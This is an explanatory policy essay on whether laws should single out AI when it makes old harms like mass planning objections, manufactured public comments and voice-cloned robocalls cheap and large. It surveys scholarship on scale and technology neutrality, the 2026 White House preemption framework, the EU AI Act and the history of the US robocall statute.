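# When AI makes an old harm cheap and large: should the law name the technology?

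## What changes when an old harm becomes cheap, and what a rule can do about it

Fraud, surveillance, political persuasion and computer intrusion are all older than artificial intelligence (AI), and general law already covers most of what is wrong with them. AI lets people do more of each, for less money and in less time. Legislators can respond with an AI-specific rule, which applies only when somebody has used, built or sold AI. Or they can rely on a technology-neutral rule, which depends on the conduct or the harm, whatever tool the person used. They face this choice often. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision-making software.

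Objections to building projects show the difficulty on a small scale. When a resident of an English town writes to the council to oppose new housing, a planning officer reads and records the letter. A long, partly mistaken letter takes up a little of the council's time. One application for new homes in the Midlands drew more than 500 emails from a single resident, according to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*. AI seems to have written all of them, including an error-filled 160-page attack on the applicant's 35-page transport statement. Officers cannot discard such material unread. The Planning Advisory Service, which supports English councils, notes in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* that councils are receiving more and more AI-generated submissions, some citing invented policies or court cases.

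Effort used to keep the numbers down. It is a practical barrier, meaning a cost, delay or shortage of labour that keeps a harm rare without any law. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, published on Schneier on Security, describes how many institutions relied on the same barrier, including courts, newspapers and academic journals. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated, and later reopened.

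### Four changes that can come separately

"Scale" is a loose word for what happened to the planning officers. When a machine takes over an act, four things can change: how often people do it (volume), what each instance costs them, how quickly it takes effect (speed), and how closely it fits its target (personalization). These changes often occur together, so it is easy to treat them as one and pick a remedy that deals with only one of the four.

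The number of public comments can jump without AI. Takemura (2026) reported in *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* that the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region normally receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. Before its board voted on new clean-air rules affecting gas appliances, a campaign against the rules produced more than 20,000 messages. The chief executive of CiviClick, the company behind the campaign, attributed this to "grueling work" and outreach to over half a million people, in remarks reprinted by Government Technology. CiviClick sells AI tools for personalizing messages, but its chief executive denied to Canary Media, which published Takemura's article, that the company had used them in this campaign.

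AI can make an old harm easier to cause without making it widespread. In a planning appeal in Wiltshire, the inspector suspected that one objector had used AI without declaring it. The only document at issue was the objector's statement of case, which would have been "a significant undertaking even for the most experienced planning consultant". A service called Objector now sells policy-based objections for £45. Its co-founder told The Negotiator, in *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*, that it "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford consultants. She has a point, and any rule that restores the old cost will also remove that benefit.

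A lower cost also doesn't always increase measured harm. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, found that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs in experiments but found little evidence that it manipulates people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

How fast a harm happens matters separately from its scale. Curl and Rozenshtein contrast a deepfake that goes viral in the last days of an election with a biased system for granting loans. The loan system may judge a great many people, while the deepfake may be a single video, but the loan system's damage builds up slowly enough for a regulator to notice and correct it. When harm happens faster than any court or agency can act, a rule isn't much use unless it works before the harm occurs.

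Personalization matters mostly because it makes mass letters harder to group. Organisers could always persuade thousands of supporters to sign the same letter, but the recipient could put the identical copies in one pile. AI can vary and tailor the text of each letter. Longwall describes an objector who accidentally sent the council an entire ChatGPT conversation. After getting a first draft, the resident asked whether there was anything to add, and the chatbot supplied flood risk, heritage and community identity, none of which the resident had mentioned. An officer reading only the finished letter would have taken these for local worries.

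### More of the same harm, or a harm of a new kind

In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, the law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026) complain that lawmakers and judges use "scale" by intuition, usually to mean a larger amount. They distinguish two meanings. *Scale is more* where the same type of effect grows with the amount of activity. In the simplest case, if one act does harm *x*, then *n* acts do harm *nx*, though the relationship need not be linear. *Scale is different* where new kinds of effects appear only above some amount of activity. Their plainest example is vaccination, since herd immunity belongs to a population rather than to any single patient. On their account, a country that reaches 80% of the necessary vaccination rate does not get 80% of the protection, because the virus keeps circulating and may mutate into strains that also infect vaccinated people.

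Much of the law treats a large harm as a multiple of a small one. McKenna and Hartzog cite the legal scholar Paul Ohm's example of American wiretapping penalties, which are $10,000 for each victim. They do not dismiss this approach. Courts judging negligence compare the likely loss with the cost of preventing it, so a larger loss can lead them to find negligence where a smaller one would not. An increase in the amount of harm can be enough to justify a new rule.

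McKenna and Hartzog, though, focus on what multiplication misses, and they describe four overlapping ways in which scale can be different. One is that the harm can reach different people. A company that holds data on millions of customers can find patterns and apply them to people who never gave it any data. Another is that new problems can emerge. Here they draw on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who studied arbitrary decisions by algorithms. An employer who rejects applicants for a silly reason does limited damage, because other employers will reject people for different reasons. But if all employers buy the same screening software, the same people are rejected everywhere.

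Old assumptions can fail as well. Much privacy law rests on notice and consent, in which a company explains what it will do with personal data and the user agrees or declines. This looks sensible for one company, but someone who meets such a request on every website cannot make a meaningful choice about any of them. Finally, the workable remedies can change. A lawsuit may deal with one deceptive statement but be futile against a machine that produces them continuously. McKenna and Hartzog add that if there are a billion such statements, it matters a great deal whether a hundred people or a million are behind them.

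Lawmakers who think of scale only as "more" of the same harm can fail in three ways. McKenna and Hartzog call the first a failure of recognition: each instance looks trivial, so nobody notices the harm. An interface that makes a subscription awkward to cancel wastes a few minutes, and that one product will pass a risk assessment. A failure of framing means defining the problem too narrowly. A government that leaves cryptocurrency entirely to the securities regulator overlooks the environmental damage from mining it. A failure of intervention means choosing the wrong regulator or acting at the wrong time, usually too late. Their example is facial recognition. Regulators hesitate until they can point to an injured individual, while the technology spreads to phones, doorbells and airports and becomes steadily more expensive to remove. McKenna and Hartzog take this as support for the precautionary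 principle, under which a regulator facing uncertainty and serious potential harm should err on the side of prevention.

They deny that this is a general case for more rules. Unusual conduct can hurt people because nobody is ready for it. Once it becomes normal, people and institutions adapt, and each act may do less harm. For example, quiet electric cars endangered pedestrians who listened for engines, so regulators required artificial engine noise. When most cars are electric, pedestrians will probably stop relying on their ears, and the case for the noise will weaken.

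Planning offices have started to adapt too. *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), by the British housing ministry's MHCLG Digital, describes a trial near Cambridge in which a language model summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, a job that took 18.5 hours by hand. If reading letters becomes as quick as writing them, 500 emails are little more than a nuisance. But the trial covered consultations on guidance documents, and an officer cannot learn from a quick summary whether the people named on the letters wrote them or believe them.

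Whether a flood of public comments is more of an old harm or a different harm depends on what one thinks a consultation is for. An English planning officer could reasonably call it more of the same, because officers weigh an objection on its planning merits whether one person raises it or dozens do, so the five-hundredth email adds reading time. A member of the Los Angeles board might call it different, because there the number of messages was itself evidence of what the public wanted. According to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), that number carried some weight with the regulator, whose board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. Once organisers can manufacture messages, the board can't learn what the public wants from the count, and genuine letters lose their force too.

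No measurement settles whether an effect of scale is "more" or "different". McKenna and Hartzog define the two categories without saying who should apply them, and they waver themselves. Early in the article they insist that when a harm finally outweighs a benefit, the change may still be only "more". Later they count crossing such a threshold as one way scale can be different, and they concede that the burden of endless consent requests could fit either category. In practice, whoever drafts the rule or decides the case makes the classification, and an advocate who wants a new rule has an incentive to call the effect different. The distinction is useful to consider early on, but as a legal test it would mostly shift the argument to which category applies.

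Whether or not a law names AI, lawmakers need a baseline for judging *marginal risk*, the harm AI adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that email filters catch targeted fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. AI-generated sexual images of children, by contrast, may overwhelm the police. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identifies a weakness in the measure: many increases in risk, each small compared with the last, can add up to a large one. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of openly released models still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

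### From enforcing old law to duties on developers

The mildest response is to enforce existing law. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a lawyer must check citations whether they come from a legal database or a chatbot, and that hacking with AI is still hacking. State attorneys general can make this clear through guidance and sanctions, without a new offence. Sometimes enforcement requires a short statute. California's AB 316 mentions AI only to keep existing liability rules working. It stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

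A legislature or agency can instead rewrite the general rule in neutral terms. Longwall suggests word limits and strict closing dates for planning objections. These would apply equally to residents who write without AI, which is a real burden on them, but officials would not have to find out how each objection was written.

Stronger rules single out the use of AI, through disclosure duties or extra penalties. Supporters of the equal-treatment principle, which holds that what is lawful without AI should be lawful with it, will begin to object at this point. Since September 2024, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles appeals in England, has asked participants to declare AI use, label the affected content and accept responsibility for its accuracy. Honest people will comply, but the inspectorate has to detect those who don't. In the United States, more than half of the states require disclaimers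 on deceptive AI-generated campaign material or ban it, but federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's versions on constitutional free-speech grounds.

A rule can go further than disclosure and ban a tool or one use of it. Illinois banned AI therapy chatbots in 2025, and several American cities forbid their police to use facial recognition. Longwall rejects a ban for planning letters, because officials cannot reliably spot AI text and few people mind software that tidies up a resident's own thoughts.

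The rules at the far end place duties on the companies that build AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, cover large developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, or face civil penalties. The advantage of such laws is that a duty on a developer can affect everyone who uses the model. They may also restrict each user less than a ban does. Illinois banned an entire service, while SB 53 leaves people free to use a model as they did before.

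### Defining AI, and choosing whom to bind

A rule that singles out AI has to define it, which is hard to do well. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, checked existing definitions against the requirements for a legal definition and found that they failed the most important ones. People use the term for search engines, chatbots, pricing algorithms and robots. A definition wide enough for all of these will also cover software that nobody is worried about, and a list of today's techniques will become outdated. Schuett would leave the term out and define the source of the risk, which could be a technique such as reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the environment. This is more precise, but legislators have to know which risk they want to address, and revisit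 the rule when another appears.

Another problem with a disclosure rule is that it must define what counts as using AI. One reader of the Longwall article objected that labelling the altered passages makes little sense, because people draft with AI over many sessions.

Some legislators have tried size as a criterion. McKenna and Hartzog cite a 2023 bill from the US senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would place extra duties only on the largest platforms, using thresholds such as 50 million monthly American users. Counting users is easier than defining intelligence, but a size test would not cover one resident who sends 500 emails.

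A rule has to bind somebody, however good its definition. Curl and Rozenshtein list seven groups between a chip and a harm: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, platforms that distribute the results, and end users. Rules for the groups closest to the chip are blunt, because the same computing capacity can draft a fraudulent email or a legitimate advertisement. Deployers and users know the context, so rules for them can be more exact, but there are many of them and some are anonymous or abroad.

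Two ideas help in choosing a target. One is to look for a *chokepoint*, a step that many offenders must pass through and few firms control. The other, from tort law, is to place liability on the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply, though Curl and Rozenshtein admit that people will often disagree about who that is. They also stress that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, which is a reason to pick a target whose compliance an agency can observe.

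A rule on planning objections could apply to the resident, the £45 service, the developer of the underlying model or the council's own website. PAS tells AI platforms in its guidelines not to encourage "automated mass submissions" and to add a footer disclosing the use of AI, but compliance is voluntary. The council could set a word limit on its submission form without anyone else's cooperation.

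In Los Angeles, a rule against AI-written comments would have officials arguing over whether CiviClick used AI, which the company denies. A rule requiring every campaign firm to keep proof that each sender agreed would directly address what those three people complained of, without anyone having to establish whether AI wrote the messages.

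## The proposal that what is lawful without AI should stay lawful with it

A duty on campaign firms to keep proof of consent would apply whether or not they used AI. In 2026 Donald Trump's administration proposed to steer every American state towards rules of that kind. The last part of the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, recommends that Congress override, or *preempt*, state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It also recommends that states should not "unduly burden Americans' use of AI" for "activity that would be ...".

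This is the equal-treatment principle, qualified by the word "unduly". A strict version would forbid any burden that falls only on AI users. Under this wording, a state could argue that a one-line disclosure is too small a burden to count, and judges would have to decide. The framework leaves "considerable uncertainty" about which state rules Congress would let stand, according to a law firm's summary, Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Supporters read the sentence broadly. The libertarian magazine Reason says in *Trump Just Released a Framework to Govern AI* (2026) that it amounts to a "right to compute", which a New Hampshire bill would establish at state level.

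States could still enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users, and the White House specifically mentions laws that protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers. They could also decide where data centres go and set rules for their own use of AI, for example in policing and schools. A state could therefore rely on its ordinary fraud statute to prosecute a swindler who used a cloned voice, and the local bans on police facial recognition would probably survive.

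The No Robo Bosses Act, a bill now before California's legislators, would be harder to defend. Levy (2026) reports in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that it would prohibit employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers. Californian employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. Because dismissal is lawful without AI, the state would have to show that the bill did not place an undue burden on the software.

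The White House also wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, and from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The law firm Proskauer compares this protection for developers to Section 230, the American statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It adds that the limits of the protection are unclear because general law would still apply to developers. Together these requests would leave a state little choice about whom to regulate. If it can neither put special duties on developers nor restrict a lawful use, it has to pursue offenders one at a time under general law, which works while there are few of them.

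The administration also does not apply the principle consistently. In the same document, it asks Congress for age checks on AI services that children are likely to use, and for features that reduce the risk of self-harm. It suggests a federal right against AI-generated replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody and news. That rule would not apply to an impressionist who imitates the same voice. People can reasonably support these AI-specific rules, but anyone who does has accepted that using a machine sometimes changes the nature of an act. Saubestre (2026), in *Trump’s AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed*, complains that the framework addresses the "visible, discrete, and politically legible" harms this way but gives people no comparable protection from biased decisions about jobs, housing and credit.

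### What Congress did with it

In the summer of 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a cruder version of this proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state laws without waiting for Congress. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the order had little effect. By its March deadline, only the Justice Department had done what the order required, by setting up a task force to sue states. In April the department joined a suit by the AI company X.AI against Colorado's AI law, and a court blocked enforcement. But each lawsuit can remove only one statute, and the plaintiff has to show that the statute is unconstitutional. The March framework moved the effort back to Congress.

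The most serious bill to follow, the Great American AI Act, is quite different. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. It came days after Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would preempt only state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development", and only for three years. Jung points out that it leaves alone general law and state laws on what happens after release, including the "use of any artificial intelligence system, product, or service".

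The draft's two sponsors kept the override of state rules on building AI but dropped the override of state rules on using it. Under their text, Illinois could keep its ban on AI therapy and California could pass its bill on dismissals, which are the laws an equal-treatment clause would threaten most.

The concession didn't win enough support. A House commission on AI replied that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and its Democratic co-chair, Valerie Foushee, denounced every attempt to preempt the states. Anthropic, a large developer, wanted any ambiguity resolved in the states' favour. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the act as the legislative text for one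 part of the June draft.

Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that no AI bill had a critical mass of support by mid-September, and that the Obernolte-Trahan measure still included a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Trump had bluntly argued for relying on general law: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) suggests that the new Congress may bring a federal standard, but expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election.

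Levy reports that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all restricted how chatbots interact with people, especially children. White House pressure had some effect. A bill in Utah stalled after the administration sent legislators a one-sentence memo opposing it, and the speaker of Florida's House held back the governor's AI bill, arguing that regulation was a federal job. There is currently no federal rule, so a state that defers to Washington in this way is left without one.

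### The case for judging the harm and ignoring the tool

The idea behind the clause is much older than the framework, and the arguments for it are stronger than its record in Congress suggests. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued at a conference on internet law that the field was not a distinct subject. In his talk, "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse", he recalled a dean who was proud that the University of Chicago taught no course on the law of the horse. Courts had decided many cases about selling horses, being kicked by them, racing them and treating them when they were ill. But a student who collected those cases would learn little, because the cases belong to contract, personal injury, licensing and professional negligence. Easterbrook thought it better to learn the general rules and apply them to horses or computer networks. He also warned that legislators make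 many mistakes, and more when a technology is changing fast. He thought they would do better to make property rights clear and let people bargain.

The argument carries over to AI quite well. A pensioner who loses her savings to a false email loses the same amount whether a criminal or a language model wrote it. If using a model brings a heavier sentence, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant used one, and a gang that pays people to write the emails gets a lighter sentence for the same theft. Legislators also have to define AI. The difficulties Schuett raises with that definition go beyond drafting, because a definition can stop covering the machines in use while the harm continues, as happened with American robocalls.

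A rule that names the tool also burdens every innocent user in order to reach the few who misuse it. Most people who draft a letter with AI have nothing to hide, and some could not easily have written it alone. Writing in Reason, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praises the framework as a "try-first" approach, in contrast to one that regulates first. Its attraction is that people can start a useful application without permission, while anyone who does harm with it is still responsible for that harm.

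Regulators of both parties have accepted the other half of the principle, that using AI does not exempt anyone from the law. In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and three other federal bodies issued a joint statement promising to enforce existing law against automated systems. The FTC's chair at the time, Lina Khan, said that there was no AI exemption to the laws on the books. Under Trump the agency has been more lenient, but Proskauer finds that it still prefers to enforce existing law and acts against AI-powered fraud and companies that make false claims about their AI products.

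The two administrations disagreed about Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had used it to generate thousands of reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order that banned the service from generating any reviews or testimonials. In December 2025 the agency, under new leadership, set the order aside, objecting to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

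The facts of this case support equal treatment. Writing a review is lawful, the order covered honest reviews as well as invented ones, and the FTC can still pursue a shop that posts fakes. But the earlier commissioners had also relied on a general law, the agency's power over unfair and deceptive practices, which Congress wrote in 1914 and widened in 1938 without computers in mind. Both sets of commissioners were enforcing technology-neutral law, and they still disagreed about whether to bind the toolmaker or only its customers. A preference for general law doesn't settle that question, which may be the most important one when a single subscriber can produce thousands of reviews.

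### When neutral wording changes the result

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, answered Easterbrook in 1999 with "The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach". He argued that law is one of four things that regulate behaviour, along with social norms, prices, and "architecture", the way the physical world or software is built. When one of the other three changes, the same legal rule can have a different effect.

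One of his examples was the sale of pornography. A law could forbid shopkeepers to sell it to children, and they could easily obey because they could see which customers were children. Websites in the 1990s had no comparable way to identify children. Applying the old rule unchanged online would have either let children in or forced every adult to prove their age. His other example was privacy. Watching what somebody reads in a library takes time and is hard to hide, while a website can record every page without the reader noticing. Readers lost protection without any change in privacy law, because much of their protection had come from the difficulty of watching them rather than from law.

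Lessig answered Easterbrook's claim that nothing general can come from studying one technology. The internet revealed how much practical barriers had limited what people did, which is hard to see from within contract law or the law of negligence. But Lessig did not show that every new technology needs its own statute. Changes in architecture may instead call for a neutral rule with different content, or for a change to the software.

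Paul Ohm went further in "The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws" (2010). He thought that the durability lawmakers usually praise in neutral wording was a fault in laws that give power to the police. If a statute names a technology, it doesn't cover the next one people adopt, so the government has to return to the legislature and justify the power again. A neutral statute covers the new technology without another vote.

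The American rules on recording dialled numbers show that changing a few words in a statute can greatly widen police powers. Under a 1986 statute, police could record the numbers a suspect dialled on far weaker grounds than they needed to listen to the call. In 2001 Congress replaced the telephone wording with terms that also cover routing and addressing information on computer networks. The same weaker grounds then allowed police to find out whom a suspect emailed, which can reveal much more than a list of phone numbers.

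Ohm's argument depends on whether the law grants a power or protects people. When a police power becomes outdated, citizens gain until legislators act, but when a protection against fraud becomes outdated, victims lose, and they may wait a long time if the legislature is as stuck as Congress has been over AI. That gives some reason to write prohibitions in technology-neutral terms and permissions in technology-specific ones. A neutral ban on fraud protects people from new methods as the technology develops. A neutral permission, such as the White House clause, also expands with the technology, so that whatever people may do slowly and at some expense, they may also do instantly and for almost nothing.

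The European Union's experience gives a different reason to be careful with neutrality. The principle became part of EU telecommunications law in 2002, where it meant that regulators should not favour one kind of network over another. The European Commission then applied it in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal defined AI broadly and attached duties to risky uses, such as hiring or border control, with little regard to the technique inside the system, so it had no obvious place for a model without a particular use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

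France, Germany and Italy resisted a two-tier system for such models, arguing that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. If they had won, the law that came into force in August 2024 would have had few rules for the developers of the best-known AI systems. In this case, departing from technology neutrality made the law broader and kept it from being outdated from the start.

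The opposite worry is that such provisions will become outdated and will favour whichever firms they happen not to cover. A threshold in arithmetic operations reflects how companies trained models in 2023. If companies learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the threshold will miss those models. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, which keeps the law current but removes the fresh parliamentary vote that Ohm valued.

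The episode bears only indirectly on the White House clause. The AI Act names AI throughout and is neutral only between kinds of AI, whereas the American clause requires neutrality between AI and everything else. Someone could think that Europe was right to single out general-purpose models and still hold that a fraudster's choice of software is irrelevant. The episode does show that a test based on what a tool is used for works badly when the tool has no fixed use. But it concerns only the law's scope on paper, since the Act has not been in force long enough for anyone to know how well the added provisions will work over time.

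### Lawful because acceptable, or lawful because rare

The equal-treatment clause rests on the assumption that anything lawful without AI is lawful because legislators found it acceptable. Sometimes they did, as with pamphlets and newspapers. Courts and legislatures have argued about these for centuries, and democracies protect them knowing how many readers they can reach. A new rule against pamphlets that AI makes cheaper to produce has to overcome that judgement.

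But much conduct is lawful only because nobody ever had a reason to forbid it. English councils never limited the number of objections a resident could send, but it would be odd to call that a decision to allow 500. If the law treats conduct the same with and without AI, it will keep allowing such conduct after AI has removed the practical barrier that made it harmless. Fishing law has long dealt with the same problem. An angler and a trawler both take fish from the sea, but few people think it unfair that the trawler needs a stricter licence.

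Saubestre disputes the same assumption, that AI only accelerates what people already do. She compares a landlord who turns down one applicant after a background check with a landlord whose AI system screens thousands of applicants using patterns from decades of discrimination, and she calls the second harm "categorically different".

Existing law partly answers this example. American housing law already forbids some policies that have a discriminatory effect, even where the landlord intended none, and the White House would let states enforce general laws of that sort. The clause would not protect screening that is unlawful without AI. But such screening is hard to detect, because each applicant sees a single refusal and only somebody with all the results could see the pattern. Colorado's new law would help, because it requires companies to tell people when AI influences a decision about their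 housing or job. Yet a landlord who chooses tenants by hand has no general duty to explain the method, so the Colorado law is the kind of AI-specific burden that the clause puts in doubt. The clause might therefore remove the means of noticing violations, even though it would leave the prohibition in place.

A state can respond to such a gap by rewriting the general rule instead of adding one that names AI, and the White House would not object in principle. California could require a named manager to review every dismissal, which would also cover employers who use a spreadsheet to decide whom to fire. But this would add a step for employers who have never used AI and whose dismissals caused no concern.

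For tenant screening, a state could instead require an annual bias check from any landlord who handles more than, say, a thousand applications. This rule names no technology, exempts someone renting out a spare room, and depends on the number of decisions, which is what allowed the damage to build up. It would work against one very large landlord but not against several hundred small ones who all buy the same screening program, because each would fall below the threshold. To reach them, the state would have to put the duty on the company that sells the program and specify in the statute what kind of program it meant.

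## Robocalls: a law that named the machine

Congress had to write that kind of specification in 1991, for telephone equipment. Before automation, a worker had to find a number, dial it, wait for an answer and talk, so a firm with ten callers could hold only ten sales conversations at once. Automatic diallers then found and dialled the numbers, and recorded messages replaced the live caller, so a firm could call another thousand homes with no extra labour. Each person who answered an unwanted call still had to stop what they were doing and pick up the phone.

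Telemarketing was already a large business when Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Congress found that more than 300,000 solicitors called more than 18 million Americans every day. Over half the states restricted such calls, but sellers could evade a state's law by calling from another state.

Congress put the Act's tightest limits on equipment. Under the resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, callers need the recipient's prior consent to call a mobile phone with an automatic dialling system (an autodialler) or an "artificial or prerecorded voice", except in emergencies or when regulators have exempted the call. Congress could have regulated only the nuisance, by limiting sales calls however the seller made them. The Act did some of this too, and led to the National Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003 and covers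 live salespeople as well as machines.

The machines did damage that human callers rarely did. A dialler that picks numbers at random will sometimes ring an emergency line, and one that dials in order can tie up every line in a hospital whose numbers run in sequence. According to the 1991 findings, householders also objected to automated calls "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". A rule on equipment suits that complaint because nobody has to judge the message. Such a rule is also safer under the American constitution's protection of speech. In 2015 Congress exempted calls that collect government debts from the ban. Five years later the Supreme Court struck down the exemption because it favoured one kind of message, but kept the rest of the ban.

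### A definition built around guesswork

The law defines an autodialler as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number ...", and dial them. Such a machine makes up numbers, at random or by counting (555-0101, 555-0102 and so on), and rings them. This method suited sellers who had no list of likely customers. Midland Credit Management (2020), a debt collector with an interest in a narrow definition, argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that telemarketers had "distinctively relied" on such dialling.

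As lists of phone numbers became cheap, callers stopped guessing numbers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, tried to keep up in 2015 by reading the law's definition of an autodialler to include equipment that would become one only with different software. One FCC commissioner dissented, writing that the order "twists the law's words even further". A federal appeals court rejected the broad reading in 2018, partly because it could have classed every smartphone as an autodialler.

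The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, kept getting texts about logins to an account linked to his phone number and could not get them to stop. He sued on behalf of himself and others in the same position. The Act allows $500 for each unlawful call, and three times as much if the caller broke the law knowingly. *Unplanned Obsolescence*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, notes that there is no cap. A million unlawful texts could therefore cost the sender at least $500 million.

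Facebook replied that its system contained no number generator. It kept a database of numbers and sent a text when somebody logged in from a new device. The case then depended on which verbs the law's phrase about a number generator modified. Duguid argued that it modified only "produce", so any machine that stored and dialled numbers would qualify, including Facebook's. Facebook argued that it also modified "store", so a machine without a generator could never qualify.

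All nine justices ruled for Facebook, though Justice Alito did not join the opinion. The Court reasoned that readers ordinarily apply a phrase that follows a list of verbs to the whole list. "Store" and "produce" also share an object, "telephone numbers to be called", and a comma separates them from the phrase about the generator, which suggests that the phrase applies to both verbs. The Court also noted that Congress had been worried about blocked emergency lines and jammed switchboards. Machines that generate numbers cause those problems, and Facebook's reading limited the definition to those machines. Finally, Duguid's reading would have covered virtually every modern mobile phone, since they all store and dial numbers.

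Duguid also warned that number generators were a "senescent technology", so a definition that depended on them would soon cover very little. The Court said that he might be right, but that it could not rewrite the Act to update it.

Most modern diallers were now outside the definition because they call numbers from a list instead of generating them. A shop has its customers' numbers, a debt collector has its debtors', and a fraudster can buy a list. Software that works through a list can dial as fast as software that generates numbers. Some plaintiffs argued that a program qualifies if it uses a random number generator to choose the order in which it calls people on a list. In 2022 the appeals court that had originally sided with Duguid rejected this argument, holding that the generator must produce the telephone numbers.

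Duguid's reading of the Act was no better as policy than the Court's literal one, because it would have exposed ordinary phone users to damages that Congress designed for telemarketers. By 2021 the wording covered either almost nothing or almost everything, depending on how one read a comma. Only Congress could fix that, and it hasn't.

### A voice with nobody speaking

The decision did not affect the Act's separate restriction on an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

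Less than two weeks later the FCC, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), confirmed that the 1991 restriction covers cloned voices. This required no new legislation. Congress had never defined "artificial", and the FCC reasoned that these messages are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". In 2020 it had similarly decided that having a call centre worker choose which recorded clips to play did not turn the recordings into a live voice. The FCC also refused to make an exception for software claimed to be as good as a live agent, so the restriction covers AI systems that hold a conversation as well as those that read a script. Twenty-six state attorneys general had asked for this reading, and nobody who commented opposed it.

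The ruling made calls with AI voices subject to the same conditions as calls with tape recordings, so the restriction is not strictly an AI-specific rule. The caller needs consent and must say at the start who is responsible for the call. An advertisement must also include a way to opt out. An AI call without consent is unlawful even if it is honest.

The robocall law would still be awkward for the equal-treatment principle. A campaign volunteer may call a stranger's mobile phone without permission, but the campaign needs permission to use an AI voice. The law therefore treats AI worse than a human caller but the same as a recorded message. The White House clause would apply only to state laws, but a state with a similar law would have to argue about which comparison is correct.

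Even specialists mix up the Act's two restrictions. The Congressional Research Service, in *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), advised members of Congress that a scam call with a cloned voice would not legally be a robocall unless the scammer also used an autodialler. But the FCC's draft order from September, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), defines a robocall as one made with either an autodialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The FCC's reading follows the Act more closely, but since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, federal trial judges hearing private lawsuits have been free to reject the agency's interpretations of the Act.

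The penalties in the New Hampshire case did not depend on the new ruling. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, because the calls displayed somebody else's phone number. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for breaking the rules on verifying caller ID. Kramer also faced civil damages, according to the Associated Press report *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression in 2025. His defence was unrelated to how he made the voice. He argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it.

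This sort of deception did not need AI either. In 2020 two hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the 1991 Act. The cloned voice added a president's apparent authority to Kramer's message, but automatic calling had already made it cheap to reach thousands of voters.

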